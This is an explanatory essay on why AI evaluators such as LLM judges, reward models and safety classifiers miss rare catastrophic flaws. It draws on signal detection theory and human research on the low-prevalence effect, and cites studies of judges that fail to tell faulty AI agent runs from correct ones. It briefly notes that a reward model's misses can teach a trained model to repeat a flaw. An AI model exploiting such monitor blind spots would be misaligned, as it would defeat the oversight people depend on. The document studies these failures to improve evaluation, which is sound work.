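# Why AI evaluators may miss rare catastrophic flaws in mostly benign outputs

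## What counts as missing a rare flaw

AI evaluators are systems that score or flag the outputs of other AI systems. Companies and researchers rely on them because nobody can read everything a widely used model writes, and expert reviewers are slow and expensive. Most of the outputs an evaluator processes are harmless, but occasionally one contains a serious flaw, such as a lethal dose in a medical answer or a security hole in a program. People who screen luggage and mammograms miss a larger share of their targets when targets are rare, and AI evaluators may fail in the same way.

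Three kinds of evaluator are common. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess another model's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found judges scoring one output against a list of criteria, comparing two candidates, checking facts against a reference, and assigning safety labels. A reward model also produces a score. Developers train it on pairs of outputs in which one was preferred to the other, then use its scores to train another model. A miss by a reward model does extra damage, because the model in training gets full reward for the flawed output and may learn to repeat the flaw. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text and returns a label or a probability.

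*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), by Farrow, Li and colleagues, opens with a concrete case. The researchers take a model's answer to a medical question and have a second model change one thing in it. In their example, one version gives a safe instruction and the other gives a dose a hundred times too large. An LLM judge then grades both versions against the same rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and gives them indistinguishable scores. This can happen because the judge marks each criterion separately. If no criterion concerns the dose, the error doesn't lower the score, and the answer still gets credit for everything else.

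### Shares and rates

A flaw can be rare in two senses. Prevalence is the share of all screened items that contain a flaw, and flaw density is the share of a single item that is flawed. The dosing answer has a very low flaw density, since only one number in a page of sound advice is wrong. But prevalence is high, because Farrow and colleagues test with matched pairs, so at least half of the answers they grade contain an error. The judge therefore cannot be missing the overdose because overdoses seldom appear in the test.

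Suppose an evaluator screens 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, a prevalence of 1%. It flags 80 of the flawed outputs and 200 of the sound ones. Its detection rate (also called recall) is 80%, and its miss rate is 20%. Its false alarm rate is 200 out of 9,900, or about 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are flawed, is 80 out of 280, or 29%. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on how the evaluator treats flawed and sound outputs, while the other three rates each describe how it treats one kind of output.

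None of these figures is worth much alone. A reviewer that flags every answer catches every fault but is useless, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses the catch rate minus the false alarm rate on matched correct answers as its main measure. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted single errors in correct runs by AI agents that work with hospital records, then gave the correct and faulty runs to six LLM judges. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. Someone who looked only at the faulty runs would have concluded that the judges caught more than half of the errors, even though the judges could not tell faulty runs from correct ones.

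### Three different complaints

People who say that evaluators miss rare flaws may have any of three problems in mind.

People who say that evaluators miss rare flaws may mean that the miss rate rises as flaws get rarer, even though the flaws are just as conspicuous. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it is large in human visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% when experimenters change only prevalence. To demonstrate the effect, an experiment must show the same flaws at two or more prevalences. A high miss rate at one prevalence is a problem, but it does not show that rarity is the cause.

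Or they may mean that most alarms are false. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the warnings from her strongest judge would point to a real one, against 63% if 5% of runs did. The calculation assumes that the judge's detection and false alarm rates stay the same as faults become rarer, whereas under the low-prevalence effect they would change. She measured those rates on a set in which 416 of 669 runs (62%) contained a fault, so the assumption has to hold across a large drop in prevalence.

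False alarms can still lead to misses indirectly, when people stop heeding the warnings or switch off the device that gives them. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, recall that the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers so badly.

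The remaining complaint is that nobody knows the miss rate, because too few flaws exist to test on. Ghafouri's test set had only 12 faults in her most serious category, potential permanent harm or death. Five of the six judges missed none of them, so her table puts their miss rate at 0%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0. That interval comes from resampling the observed results, and resampling results with no misses always gives a miss rate of 0%. If the 12 faults were independent draws, a judge with a true miss rate of 22% would still have about a one in twenty chance of missing none. The sixth judge, MedGemma 27B, missed four of the 12, and its interval runs from 8% to 67%.

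To be 95% confident that an evaluator's miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs to try it on about 300 flawed items and see no misses. If 0.1% of outputs are flawed, finding 300 natural examples means checking about 300,000 outputs by hand. Checking only the flagged outputs takes less work, but it can't reveal misses, because a missed flaw is one that wasn't flagged. Swets and colleagues point out that medicine has a similar problem, since pathologists mostly examine tissue from patients who tested positive. Cracks in aircraft wings are even harder to verify, because establishing the truth about a specimen means destroying it.

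### How much evidence a flag should require

Whether a rising miss rate is a mistake depends on what the screener is trying to achieve. Signal detection theory makes this precise. It treats the evidence about each item as a single number, which tends to be higher for flawed items than for sound ones, though the two ranges overlap.

Swets and colleagues illustrate the idea with pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. The doctor has to pick a cutpoint, perhaps 30, and treat every reading at or above it as disease. Because the ranges overlap, no cutpoint separates the two groups perfectly. A lower one catches more glaucoma but alarms more healthy people, and a higher one does the reverse.

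The theory therefore describes a screener with two separate quantities. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two distributions lie. The criterion, written c, is the cutpoint, the amount of evidence that the screener requires before reporting a target. In the simplest version both distributions are normal curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formulas that recover both quantities from observed rates:

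d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. A criterion of zero is midway between the two distributions, and a positive criterion requires more evidence.

Two of Ghafouri's judges show why it matters to separate d′ from the criterion. Given the full record of each run, gpt-oss 120B detected 96% of the faults and raised false alarms on 14% of correct runs. The smaller gpt-oss 20B detected only 71%, with false alarms on 1%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.8 for the larger model and 2.9 for the smaller. The smaller model's lower detection rate is therefore due almost entirely to its criterion, which is roughly 0.9, compared with −0.3 for the larger model.

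Where should the criterion go? Let p be the prevalence. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence would be if the item were flawed than if it were sound. Multiply it by the prior odds, p/(1−p), and the result is the odds that this item is flawed, given the evidence. Flagging is the better bet when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, an observer who maximises expected value reports a target when

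likelihood ratio > ((1−p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the rule in 1954. Swets and colleagues give it in full, counting the benefit the correct decision would have brought as part of the loss from each error.

With equal-width normal curves, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′. If d′ is 3, close to the values for Ghafouri's judges, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, then at 50% prevalence the right-hand side is 1 and the criterion is zero. At 1% prevalence, the right-hand side is 99, its logarithm is 4.6, and the criterion rises to 1.53, just above the centre of the flawed distribution at 1.5. Slightly more than half of all flawed items therefore fall below the criterion, and the observer passes them.

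| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio required | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 79% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 7% | 7% |

In every row, the observer is equally good at telling flawed items from sound ones and makes the best possible decisions, given the weight assigned to each kind of error. In 100,000 outputs at 1% prevalence, the strict criterion produces about 513 misses and 120 false alarms, or 633 errors in all. Keeping the criterion at zero would cut the misses to 67 but produce some 6,600 false alarms. If all errors count equally, the strict criterion is the better policy, even though it misses about half of the flaws. At 0.1% prevalence, the ideal observer does little better than a program that passes everything unread, making about 86 errors per 100,000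 outputs compared with the program's 100.

But Swets and colleagues consider the overall percentage of correct decisions a not very useful goal, because it ignores the balance between misses and false alarms. In their example of inspecting aircraft wings for cracks, a missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers, whereas a false alarm takes an aircraft out of service unnecessarily. In the last row of the table, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which exactly cancels the rarity and returns the miss rate at 1% prevalence to 7%. For a flaw that occurs once in a million outputs, the ratio would have to be about a million. That is more realistic than it may sound, since if a false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of a reviewer's time, a miss only has to do a million dollars of damage. Missing more flaws when they are rare can therefore maximize accuracy and still be the wrong policy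 when a miss is catastrophic.

In that last row, about seven of every eight alarms are false, so lowering the criterion to reduce misses leads to the complaint about false alarms. Only better discriminability reduces both kinds of error. With misses and false alarms weighted equally and 1% prevalence, d′ would have to reach about 4.9 before the miss rate returned to 7%.

Real screeners may not follow the rule, and some do not respond to prevalence at all. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose makers chose a threshold for screening donated blood. The threshold stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people in groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Over that range, the optimal likelihood ratio falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1. A test with a fixed threshold has no low-prevalence effect because its miss rate does not change with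 prevalence, but where infection is rare, most of its positive results are false alarms. Locke and Robinson note that human observers commonly set their criterion between the neutral point and the optimum.

### Where learned evaluators might fall

A learned evaluator could resemble either the blood test or the human. An LLM judge that grades each output in a separate call doesn't see the earlier outputs, so it can't infer from them that flaws are rare. But if flaws were rare in its training examples, that might still affect how it grades.

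Researchers' findings and arguments point towards three views of how a flaw's rarity affects evaluators. The first is that an evaluator whose training data contained few flaws learns to pass them, much as an ideal observer requires stronger evidence to report a target when targets are scarce. The second is that rarity makes most of an evaluator's alarms false but doesn't change its miss rate. The third is that evaluators miss flaws because they never receive the evidence or aren't asked to check for it, and would miss them even if the flaws were common.

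## Why human screeners miss rare targets

The evidence that rarity alone makes people miss things goes back mainly to a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like baggage screeners' X-ray images, and reported whether each one contained a target. After every answer, they learned whether they had been right. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

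People who monitor a changing display for an occasional signal miss more signals when signals are rare. In those tasks, a signal can come and go while the watcher's attention is elsewhere. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, point out that in visual search people miss rare targets even when they can look at each picture for as long as they like. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list experiments that found this effect with letters, road hazards, moving displays, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

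### Radiologists, airport officers and players of a game

Most of these experiments used volunteers, and professionals might do better. To test this, Evans and colleagues took 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and slipped them into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

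The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half of the cases had cancer. Each of the 15 cancers that went unreported in the clinic was found by at least one of the six readers in the session, and seven were found by all six, so the signs of cancer were visible in those images. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the session (27%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

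A stricter criterion seems to explain some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. Under the signal detection formulas, these rates give a criterion of −0.28 in the session and 0.16 in the clinic, and a d′ of 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic. If d′ had also been 1.8 in the clinic, a false alarm rate of 20% would have meant a miss rate of about 17%, not 30%. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, the difference in d′ could be due to chance. It could also come from something other than rarity, because the two conditions differed in more than prevalence.

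Evans and colleagues admit this and explain why a cleaner experiment would be impractical. If they had added enough cancers to the clinic's workload to reach even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. Recreating a prevalence near 1% in the laboratory would have required the radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms. They also argue that any rival explanation must account for people performing worse when they think they are treating real patients, even though motivation should have had the opposite effect. That is a fair reply about motivation, but a working day may also bring interruptions and a backlog, which could worsen performance.

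Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport officers on rare and common targets in the same setting. They gave the officers five sets of X-rayed bags and asked them to call out any guns, knives or bombs. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers did better on the fourth set and that some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Here too, other things changed besides rarity. According to Caruso and colleagues, the officers got feedback on each answer in the fourth set but not in the others. The officers had also had three sets of practice before the fourth set.

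Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage. They found that detection of an item fell roughly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by a similar amount. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

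In the game, the frequency varied by kind of target, and a single kind can be far rarer than targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of cases have cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one marker of it. A screener used to finding cancers may still be poor at finding that marker. We can't tell from the game why players missed 73% of ultra-rare items, because players who had hardly ever seen an item also had little chance to learn what it looked like. Some of the misses may therefore reflect inexperience rather than the players' criterion.

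### Two thresholds

The usual explanation comes from Wolfe and Michael Van Wert, who argued in 2010 that rarity changes two separate decisions. It builds on a model of search that goes back to 1996, which Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues describe in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024). In this model, the visual system first gives every item in a picture a level of activation, which is high if the item stands out or shares features with the target. The searcher then attends, one at a time, to the items whose activation exceeds a threshold, and decides whether each is the target. The search ends when the searcher decides that an item is the target. If the searcher rejects all of these items, they report that no target is present.

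When targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before accepting an item as a target, so a gun at an odd angle may pass for a hairdryer. The amount of evidence they require is the criterion from signal detection theory, applied to a single item instead of a whole picture. Their quitting threshold also falls, so they end the search after fewer items. A gun in the corner of the bag then goes unreported because the searcher never looked at it.

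A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, and a lower quitting threshold should make people faster to answer that no target is present. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that both effects generally occur at low prevalence.

Eye tracking separates the two more directly, because it shows whether the searcher looked at a missed target. Chad Peltier and Mark Becker tracked searchers' eyes in a 2016 study in which 10% of displays contained a target. In 76% of the misses, the searcher never looked at the target, and in the rest, the searcher looked at it and rejected it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that searchers look at fewer objects per picture as targets become rarer.

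Peltier and Becker also found signs of a stricter criterion. When targets were rare, people looked more briefly at distractors and longer at targets. That makes sense if searchers begin each judgment leaning towards "distractor", so that they need little evidence to dismiss an item and a lot to accept it as a target.

The share of misses that come from stopping early probably depends on the task. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), researchers have long divided the targets that radiologists miss into ones the radiologist never looks at, ones the radiologist looks at for less than about half a second, and ones the radiologist examines at length but doesn't report. They have traditionally found the three to be about equally common. If so, radiologists never look at about a third of the abnormalities they miss, compared with three quarters in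 Peltier and Becker's displays. Wolfe suspects that this share is growing now that radiologists scroll through stacks of images, because it is hard to keep track of which parts of a three-dimensional volume they have searched.

People seem to learn how long a successful search usually takes and set their quitting threshold accordingly. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* tested this by tracking people's eyes and secretly inserting a target partway through a search, which controlled how long finding one took. People whose targets turned up after about two seconds gave up on empty displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people who searched ordinary displays. They also looked at fewer items than people whose targets turned up after four seconds.

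People who answer "no target" hundreds of times in a row get faster and more careless, but this habit can't explain the shift in their criterion. Wolfe and Van Wert tested the explanation in a simulated baggage search with targets in 98% of the bags. If frequent answers simply become fast and careless, the "target present" answers should have sped up. According to the abstract that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, they did not, even though false alarms rose and the criterion moved in the opposite direction from the one seen when targets are rare.

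### Search without an end

Becker and colleagues tested what happens when people don't have to decide when to end a search. They analysed results from 193 online volunteers, each of whom looked for a T or an L in displays of 24 similar shapes. In the static version, each display stayed up for six seconds, and volunteers pressed one key if they saw the target and another if they decided it was absent. In the moving version, shapes drifted across the screen continuously for 24 minutes, and volunteers pressed a key only when they saw a target. A target was present in 40% of the six-second periods for some volunteers and in 10% for others.

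If most of the low-prevalence effect came from quitting early, it should have shrunk in the moving version, but it didn't. Across both versions, volunteers found 48% of the targets when they were more common and 44% when they were rare, and the gap was about the same size in each version. In a second experiment, everyone searched for two targets, one of which appeared in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. Half of all displays therefore contained a target, so overall scarcity gave nobody a reason to quit sooner. Volunteers still found the more common target more often, 41% of the time compared with 37% for the rarer one.

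Becker and colleagues keep the stricter judgment of each item but replace the quitting threshold with an activation threshold, the level an item must reach before the searcher attends to it at all. They propose that this threshold rises when targets are rare, so fewer items get any scrutiny. In an ordinary search, the searcher then runs out of items to check sooner and stops early. In a moving display, some targets drift past without getting attention.

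That explanation covers both cases, but the experiments are a weak test of it against the alternatives. Nobody tracked the volunteers' eyes, and as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, people could "quit" the moving display by looking away. In the static version, unusually, a key press did not end the display, so volunteers had nothing to gain by giving up early. The similar gaps in the two versions are therefore weak evidence of how much early quitting matters when it saves time. The gaps were also small compared with the one in Peltier and Becker's work, where people found a target about twice as often when it appeared in 50% of displays as when it appeared in 10%. The displays and prevalences differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the effect is much larger when people decide for themselves when to move on.

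Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, distinguish judging an item from guessing about a whole picture. A person who has found nothing may reason that most pictures so far contained a target, and so answer "present". When targets are common, such guesses raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A continuous search has no separate pictures to guess about, and Chan and Chan found that rarity still increased misses there, without changing false alarms. So some of the higher detection rate at high prevalence in ordinary experiments may come from lucky guesses rather than better searching.

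### Sixty-two comparisons

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low prevalence (1–30%) and a medium one (40–60%). They calculated how much the criterion and d′ changed and expressed the changes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence than at medium prevalence, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 2.14 (the paper reports −1.80 because it subtracts the low-prevalence criterion from the medium one). Discriminability did not reliably change. The estimated difference was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so discriminability could be slightly lower when targets are rare. On the whole, people searching for rare targets tell targets from distractors about as well as people searching for common ones,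 but they are much less ready to say that they have found one.

We can't tell from the pooled figures which of the two thresholds moved, because each study computed the criterion from answers about whole pictures. Someone who stops early examines fewer targets and fewer distractors that could cause a false alarm, so their answers can look much like those of someone who judges each item more strictly.

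Two of the study features that Caruso and colleagues examined predicted the size of the shift: the gap in prevalence and the feedback participants received. Each additional percentage point in the gap went with a shift 0.054 standard deviations larger, so a comparison of 50% with 2% should produce a shift about one standard deviation larger than a comparison of 50% with 20%. Studies that told participants after every answer whether they were right found shifts almost one standard deviation larger than studies that gave no feedback. Summary feedback at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but all six of those estimates came from a single publication. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

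The feedback result is statistically fragile on its own. Its p-value was 0.034, and it was one of 24 such regressions, about one of which should fall below 0.05 by chance. But Caruso and colleagues had predicted it, and several experiments that directly varied feedback also support it.

The headline figure is probably too large. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, as would happen if researchers published small studies mainly when the results were striking. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between designs explain the pattern better, and they note that some of their calculations give estimates that are too low. But they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. They expect 95% of future studies to find shifts of between 0.10 and 3.50 standard deviations towards a stricter criterion. The direction of the effect is therefore hardly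 in doubt, but its size on a particular task could be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the analysis had targets in 2–5% of pictures. Few went below 1%, although Caruso and colleagues say the real prevalence in cancer screening and baggage checks is well below 1%.

### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff suggested in 2007 that people may see the rare target, but only after they have pressed the key for "absent". They had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, fruit and vegetables, clothing and birds, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. Nobody received feedback, though a message on the screen showed how common targets would be.

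| Miss rate when targets appeared in | 50% of displays | 10% of displays | 2% of displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that could not correct answers | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Group that could correct answers, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Group that could correct answers, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The group without the correction key shows the usual shift in criterion, with no change in measured sensitivity (d′). Its false alarm rate fell from 0.70% for the most common targets to 0.06% for the least common. With the miss rates in the table, that gives a d′ of 3.7 in both cases and a criterion that rises from 0.59 to 1.37. These figures rest on a handful of false alarms, so the exact match in d′ is partly luck. An ideal observer who weighted misses and false alarms equally would have raised the criterion by 1.04, while these people raised it by 0.78.

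In the group that could correct its responses, most of the effect disappeared. As targets became rare, the group's miss rate rose by 19 percentage points before corrections and by six after them. About 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. Many people evidently knew when they had missed a rare target, because they slowed down by about 160 milliseconds afterward, although nobody had told them about the mistake. This happened even in the group that couldn't make corrections.

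Fleck and Mitroff's data don't quite support their conclusion that prevalence does not affect the miss rate when people can correct their answers. The miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. This rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 targets in the rarest condition. A test that small could easily have failed to detect a real increase of that size.

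Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a paper titled "Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed". The eye-tracking results also limit how many misses hasty keypresses can explain, because a searcher who never looked at a target will rarely have anything to correct. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier penalised volunteers for answering too fast. The volunteers slowed down, but their miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that these volunteers might have spent the extra time waiting to start or watching the clock instead of searching.

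The disagreement is partly about which tasks matter. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment went through 1,400 displays, averaging less than three seconds on each. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty keypresses explain the errors of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and read fewer than 100 a day. Baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag, so they might well benefit from a way to take back an answer. Slips of the finger probably explain much of the effect in quick, simple searches but little of it in a careful reading of a mammogram.

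### Radiologists who showed no effect

Fleck and Mitroff had another reason to think rarity mattered less in medicine. In 2003 David Gur and colleagues had tested radiologists at different prevalences in a laboratory and found no significant effect on accuracy. Evans and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this result with the mammogram study, which it seems to contradict. Gur's team measured the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible criterion. The area reflects how well readers can discriminate, and it stays the same if they only become more or less willing to report a tumour. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, in a way consistent with a shift in criterion.

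Other null results are harder to dismiss. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) directly compared miss rates for lesions of differing prevalence. Searchers did not miss rare lesions more often, even if they were novices. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind. That would fit signal detection theory, in which a shift in criterion causes few extra errors when targets are easy to distinguish from everything else. It also means that nobody should expect the effect in every screening task.

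### Wandering minds

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) proposed that the problem lies in people's attention rather than their thresholds. They reasoned that a long run of displays without a target is boring, and that bored people stop concentrating. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a coloured T, which appeared in 10% of displays for some and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else.

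People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and minds wandered more when targets were rare, at least on displays that contained a target. The researchers compared statistical models of the misses. The best one used mind wandering alone, and adding target prevalence did not improve it. Taken at face value, that would mean that rarity has no effect of its own on misses.

Dewis and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The models that included prevalence did almost as well as the best model, and when the researchers estimated the effects of mind wandering and prevalence together, prevalence still had a clear effect. In their data, people whose minds had wandered were also slower to answer that a display was empty, whereas people who searched for rare targets were faster. So mind wandering doesn't seem to be what makes people give up sooner, though it may well account for some of the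 extra misses, particularly in long, monotonous sessions with nobody watching.

### When people see more of what has become rare

In some tasks, rarity makes people more willing to report a target, the opposite of what all of these explanations assume. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some of the purplish dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people began to count milder cases as threatening or unethical. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people's criterion becomes more lenient as targets become rarer, so they should miss fewer targets and raise more false alarms.

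Caruso and colleagues review experiments which suggest that feedback determines which way the criterion moves. Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right. When Wanyi Lyu and colleagues repeated this kind of task in 2021, people without feedback again widened the category, but people with feedback narrowed it, as in the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe found a similar contrast in 2022 with photographs of skin lesions, although the widening without feedback was weak. In a 2018 study, people had to spot pairs of photographs of unfamiliar faces that showed two different people. They missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback.

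In search tasks, removing feedback generally removes the effect without reversing it. Song and Wolfe found this in 2024 with hazards in road videos, and Lyu and colleagues found it in 2025 with novices and experts who had to pick out blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell, from healthy cells. In both studies, rare targets made people's criterion for reporting a target stricter when they received feedback, but barely changed it when they didn't.

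Caruso and colleagues suggest that someone who repeatedly answers "no target" without hearing whether it is correct may start to wonder whether they have misunderstood what a target is. They may then begin to accept borderline cases. Feedback removes this doubt by confirming, dozens of times in a row, that there was no target, so the searcher learns to expect none next time.

If that is right, misleading feedback should be able to push the criterion either way, and it can. Kunar and colleagues gave people a mammogram task with rare cancers and, at the end of each block, exaggerated how many they had missed. The participants came to believe cancers were more common than they were, so they became more lenient than people normally are when cancers are rare, and the usual effect reversed.

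Feedback is not strictly necessary, though. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment got none and still missed three times as many targets when targets were rare. Becker's volunteers and Dewis's also searched without it. The likely reason is that all of them had another way to find out how rare targets were. Fleck and Mitroff told participants on the screen. In the other two experiments, the target was a particular letter, which is hard to mistake once seen, so participants could keep a rough count. A person who judges shades of purple or suspicious moles can't do that, because a long run of "no" answers could mean either that targets are rare or that the person is missing them.

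Radiologists seldom learn quickly that they have missed a cancer. As Wolfe observes, the patient may leave the clinic and never return. But radiologists know from their training and years of practice that almost every screening mammogram is normal, and that knowledge may be enough to explain the misses that Evans and colleagues found in the clinic.

### What produces the effect

The most important condition is that the screener has come to expect few targets, because prevalence can't influence anyone who has no way of learning it. Most people in these experiments learned it by searching one picture after another, often with feedback, though an announcement can also create an expectation. Expectations from experience and from instructions may not have the same effect. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a January 2026 study, draws on earlier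 findings that the two change how people search in different ways, and treats how they combine under time pressure as an open question.

Feedback on each answer strengthens the expectation that targets are rare. When the category has unclear boundaries, feedback may also determine whether the criterion becomes stricter at all. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people rarely hear about their mistakes.

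Screeners can also miss a target because they stop searching too early. This matters most when a picture contains many items and moving on saves time. Preventing early stopping, as Becker did with moving displays, doesn't eliminate the effect, because a person can still require stronger evidence before calling an item a target or fail to attend to it. But a screener who had to examine every part of every item, didn't remember how earlier items turned out and never received feedback would have little opportunity on the job to develop the human habit of missing rare targets.

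## The view that evaluators trained on few flaws learn to pass them

An evaluator that gets no feedback on the job and doesn't remember earlier outputs may still have learned to pass rare flaws during training, because flaws are usually scarce in training data too. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a safety filter built for Taiwanese users. The researchers began with 21,012 distinct prompts from real chatbot conversations. Automated filters selected 930 for human annotators, who labelled only 48 as unsafe. To get to 1,302 unsafe prompts, the researchers had to add posts from an online forum and prompts written by another model.

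Machine-learning researchers call it "class imbalance" when one category, here flawed outputs, is rare in the training data. The argument for worrying about it starts from the mathematical fact that a classifier which learns perfectly from data with few flaws will require very strong evidence before it flags anything.

### How rarity gets into the weights

Most classifiers output a probability. Developers usually train them to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises each example by −ln(the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label). With enough data, the lowest average penalty comes from outputting the true probability that an item with these features is flawed, and that probability depends on how common flaws are in the training data. Call the classifier's output q and the share of flawed training examples π. Bayes' rule then gives

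ln(q/(1−q)) = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(π/(1−π))

The left side is the classifier's log-odds that the item is flawed. On the right, the likelihood ratio is the evidence from the item itself, and the other term is the same for every item. That term is zero if half of the training examples are flawed, and ln(1/999), or about −6.9, if 0.1% are.

Developers typically set a classifier to flag an item when q is above 0.5, or equivalently when the log-odds are above zero. A classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of items are flawed therefore flags an item only when the evidence favours a flaw by more than 999 to 1. With a d′ of 3, it misses 79% of the flaws, the same share as the ideal observer who counts misses and false alarms equally.

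The classifier would keep this standard even where flaws were common, because the −6.9 is now part of its weights, whereas an ideal observer would relax it. If half of the outputs it screened were flawed, the classifier would still miss 79% of the flawed ones. So on this view, the share of flaws an evaluator misses depends on how common flaws were in its training data, not on how common they are in the outputs it screens.

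The formula also holds only if the classifier gets the likelihood ratio right. In practice, the classifier has to learn what a flaw looks like from examples, and 48 may be too few. Scarcity can therefore do harm either by shifting the threshold, which raises the criterion but leaves d′ unchanged, or by leaving the classifier unable to recognise the flaw, which lowers d′.

A shifted threshold is easy to correct. The developer can flag everything with a probability above 0.1% instead of 50%, which in this example brings the miss rate back down to 7% but also flags 7% of sound outputs. But no threshold will separate flawed outputs from sound ones if the classifier never learned to tell them apart.

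### When only the threshold moves

Moving the threshold can help more than redesigning the model. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained classifiers to detect 19 human values, such as humility and hedonism, in about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Many of the values are rare. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and averaged it over the values so that rare ones counted as much as common ones.

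With the usual cut-off of 0.5, their basic classifier scored 0.282, about the same as the best entry in a 2024 competition. Choosing better cut-offs without retraining raised the score to 0.315. Extra inputs such as neighbouring sentences and word lists added at most 0.005. But 0.315 is still a poor score, so the cut-off explains only a small part of the task's difficulty.

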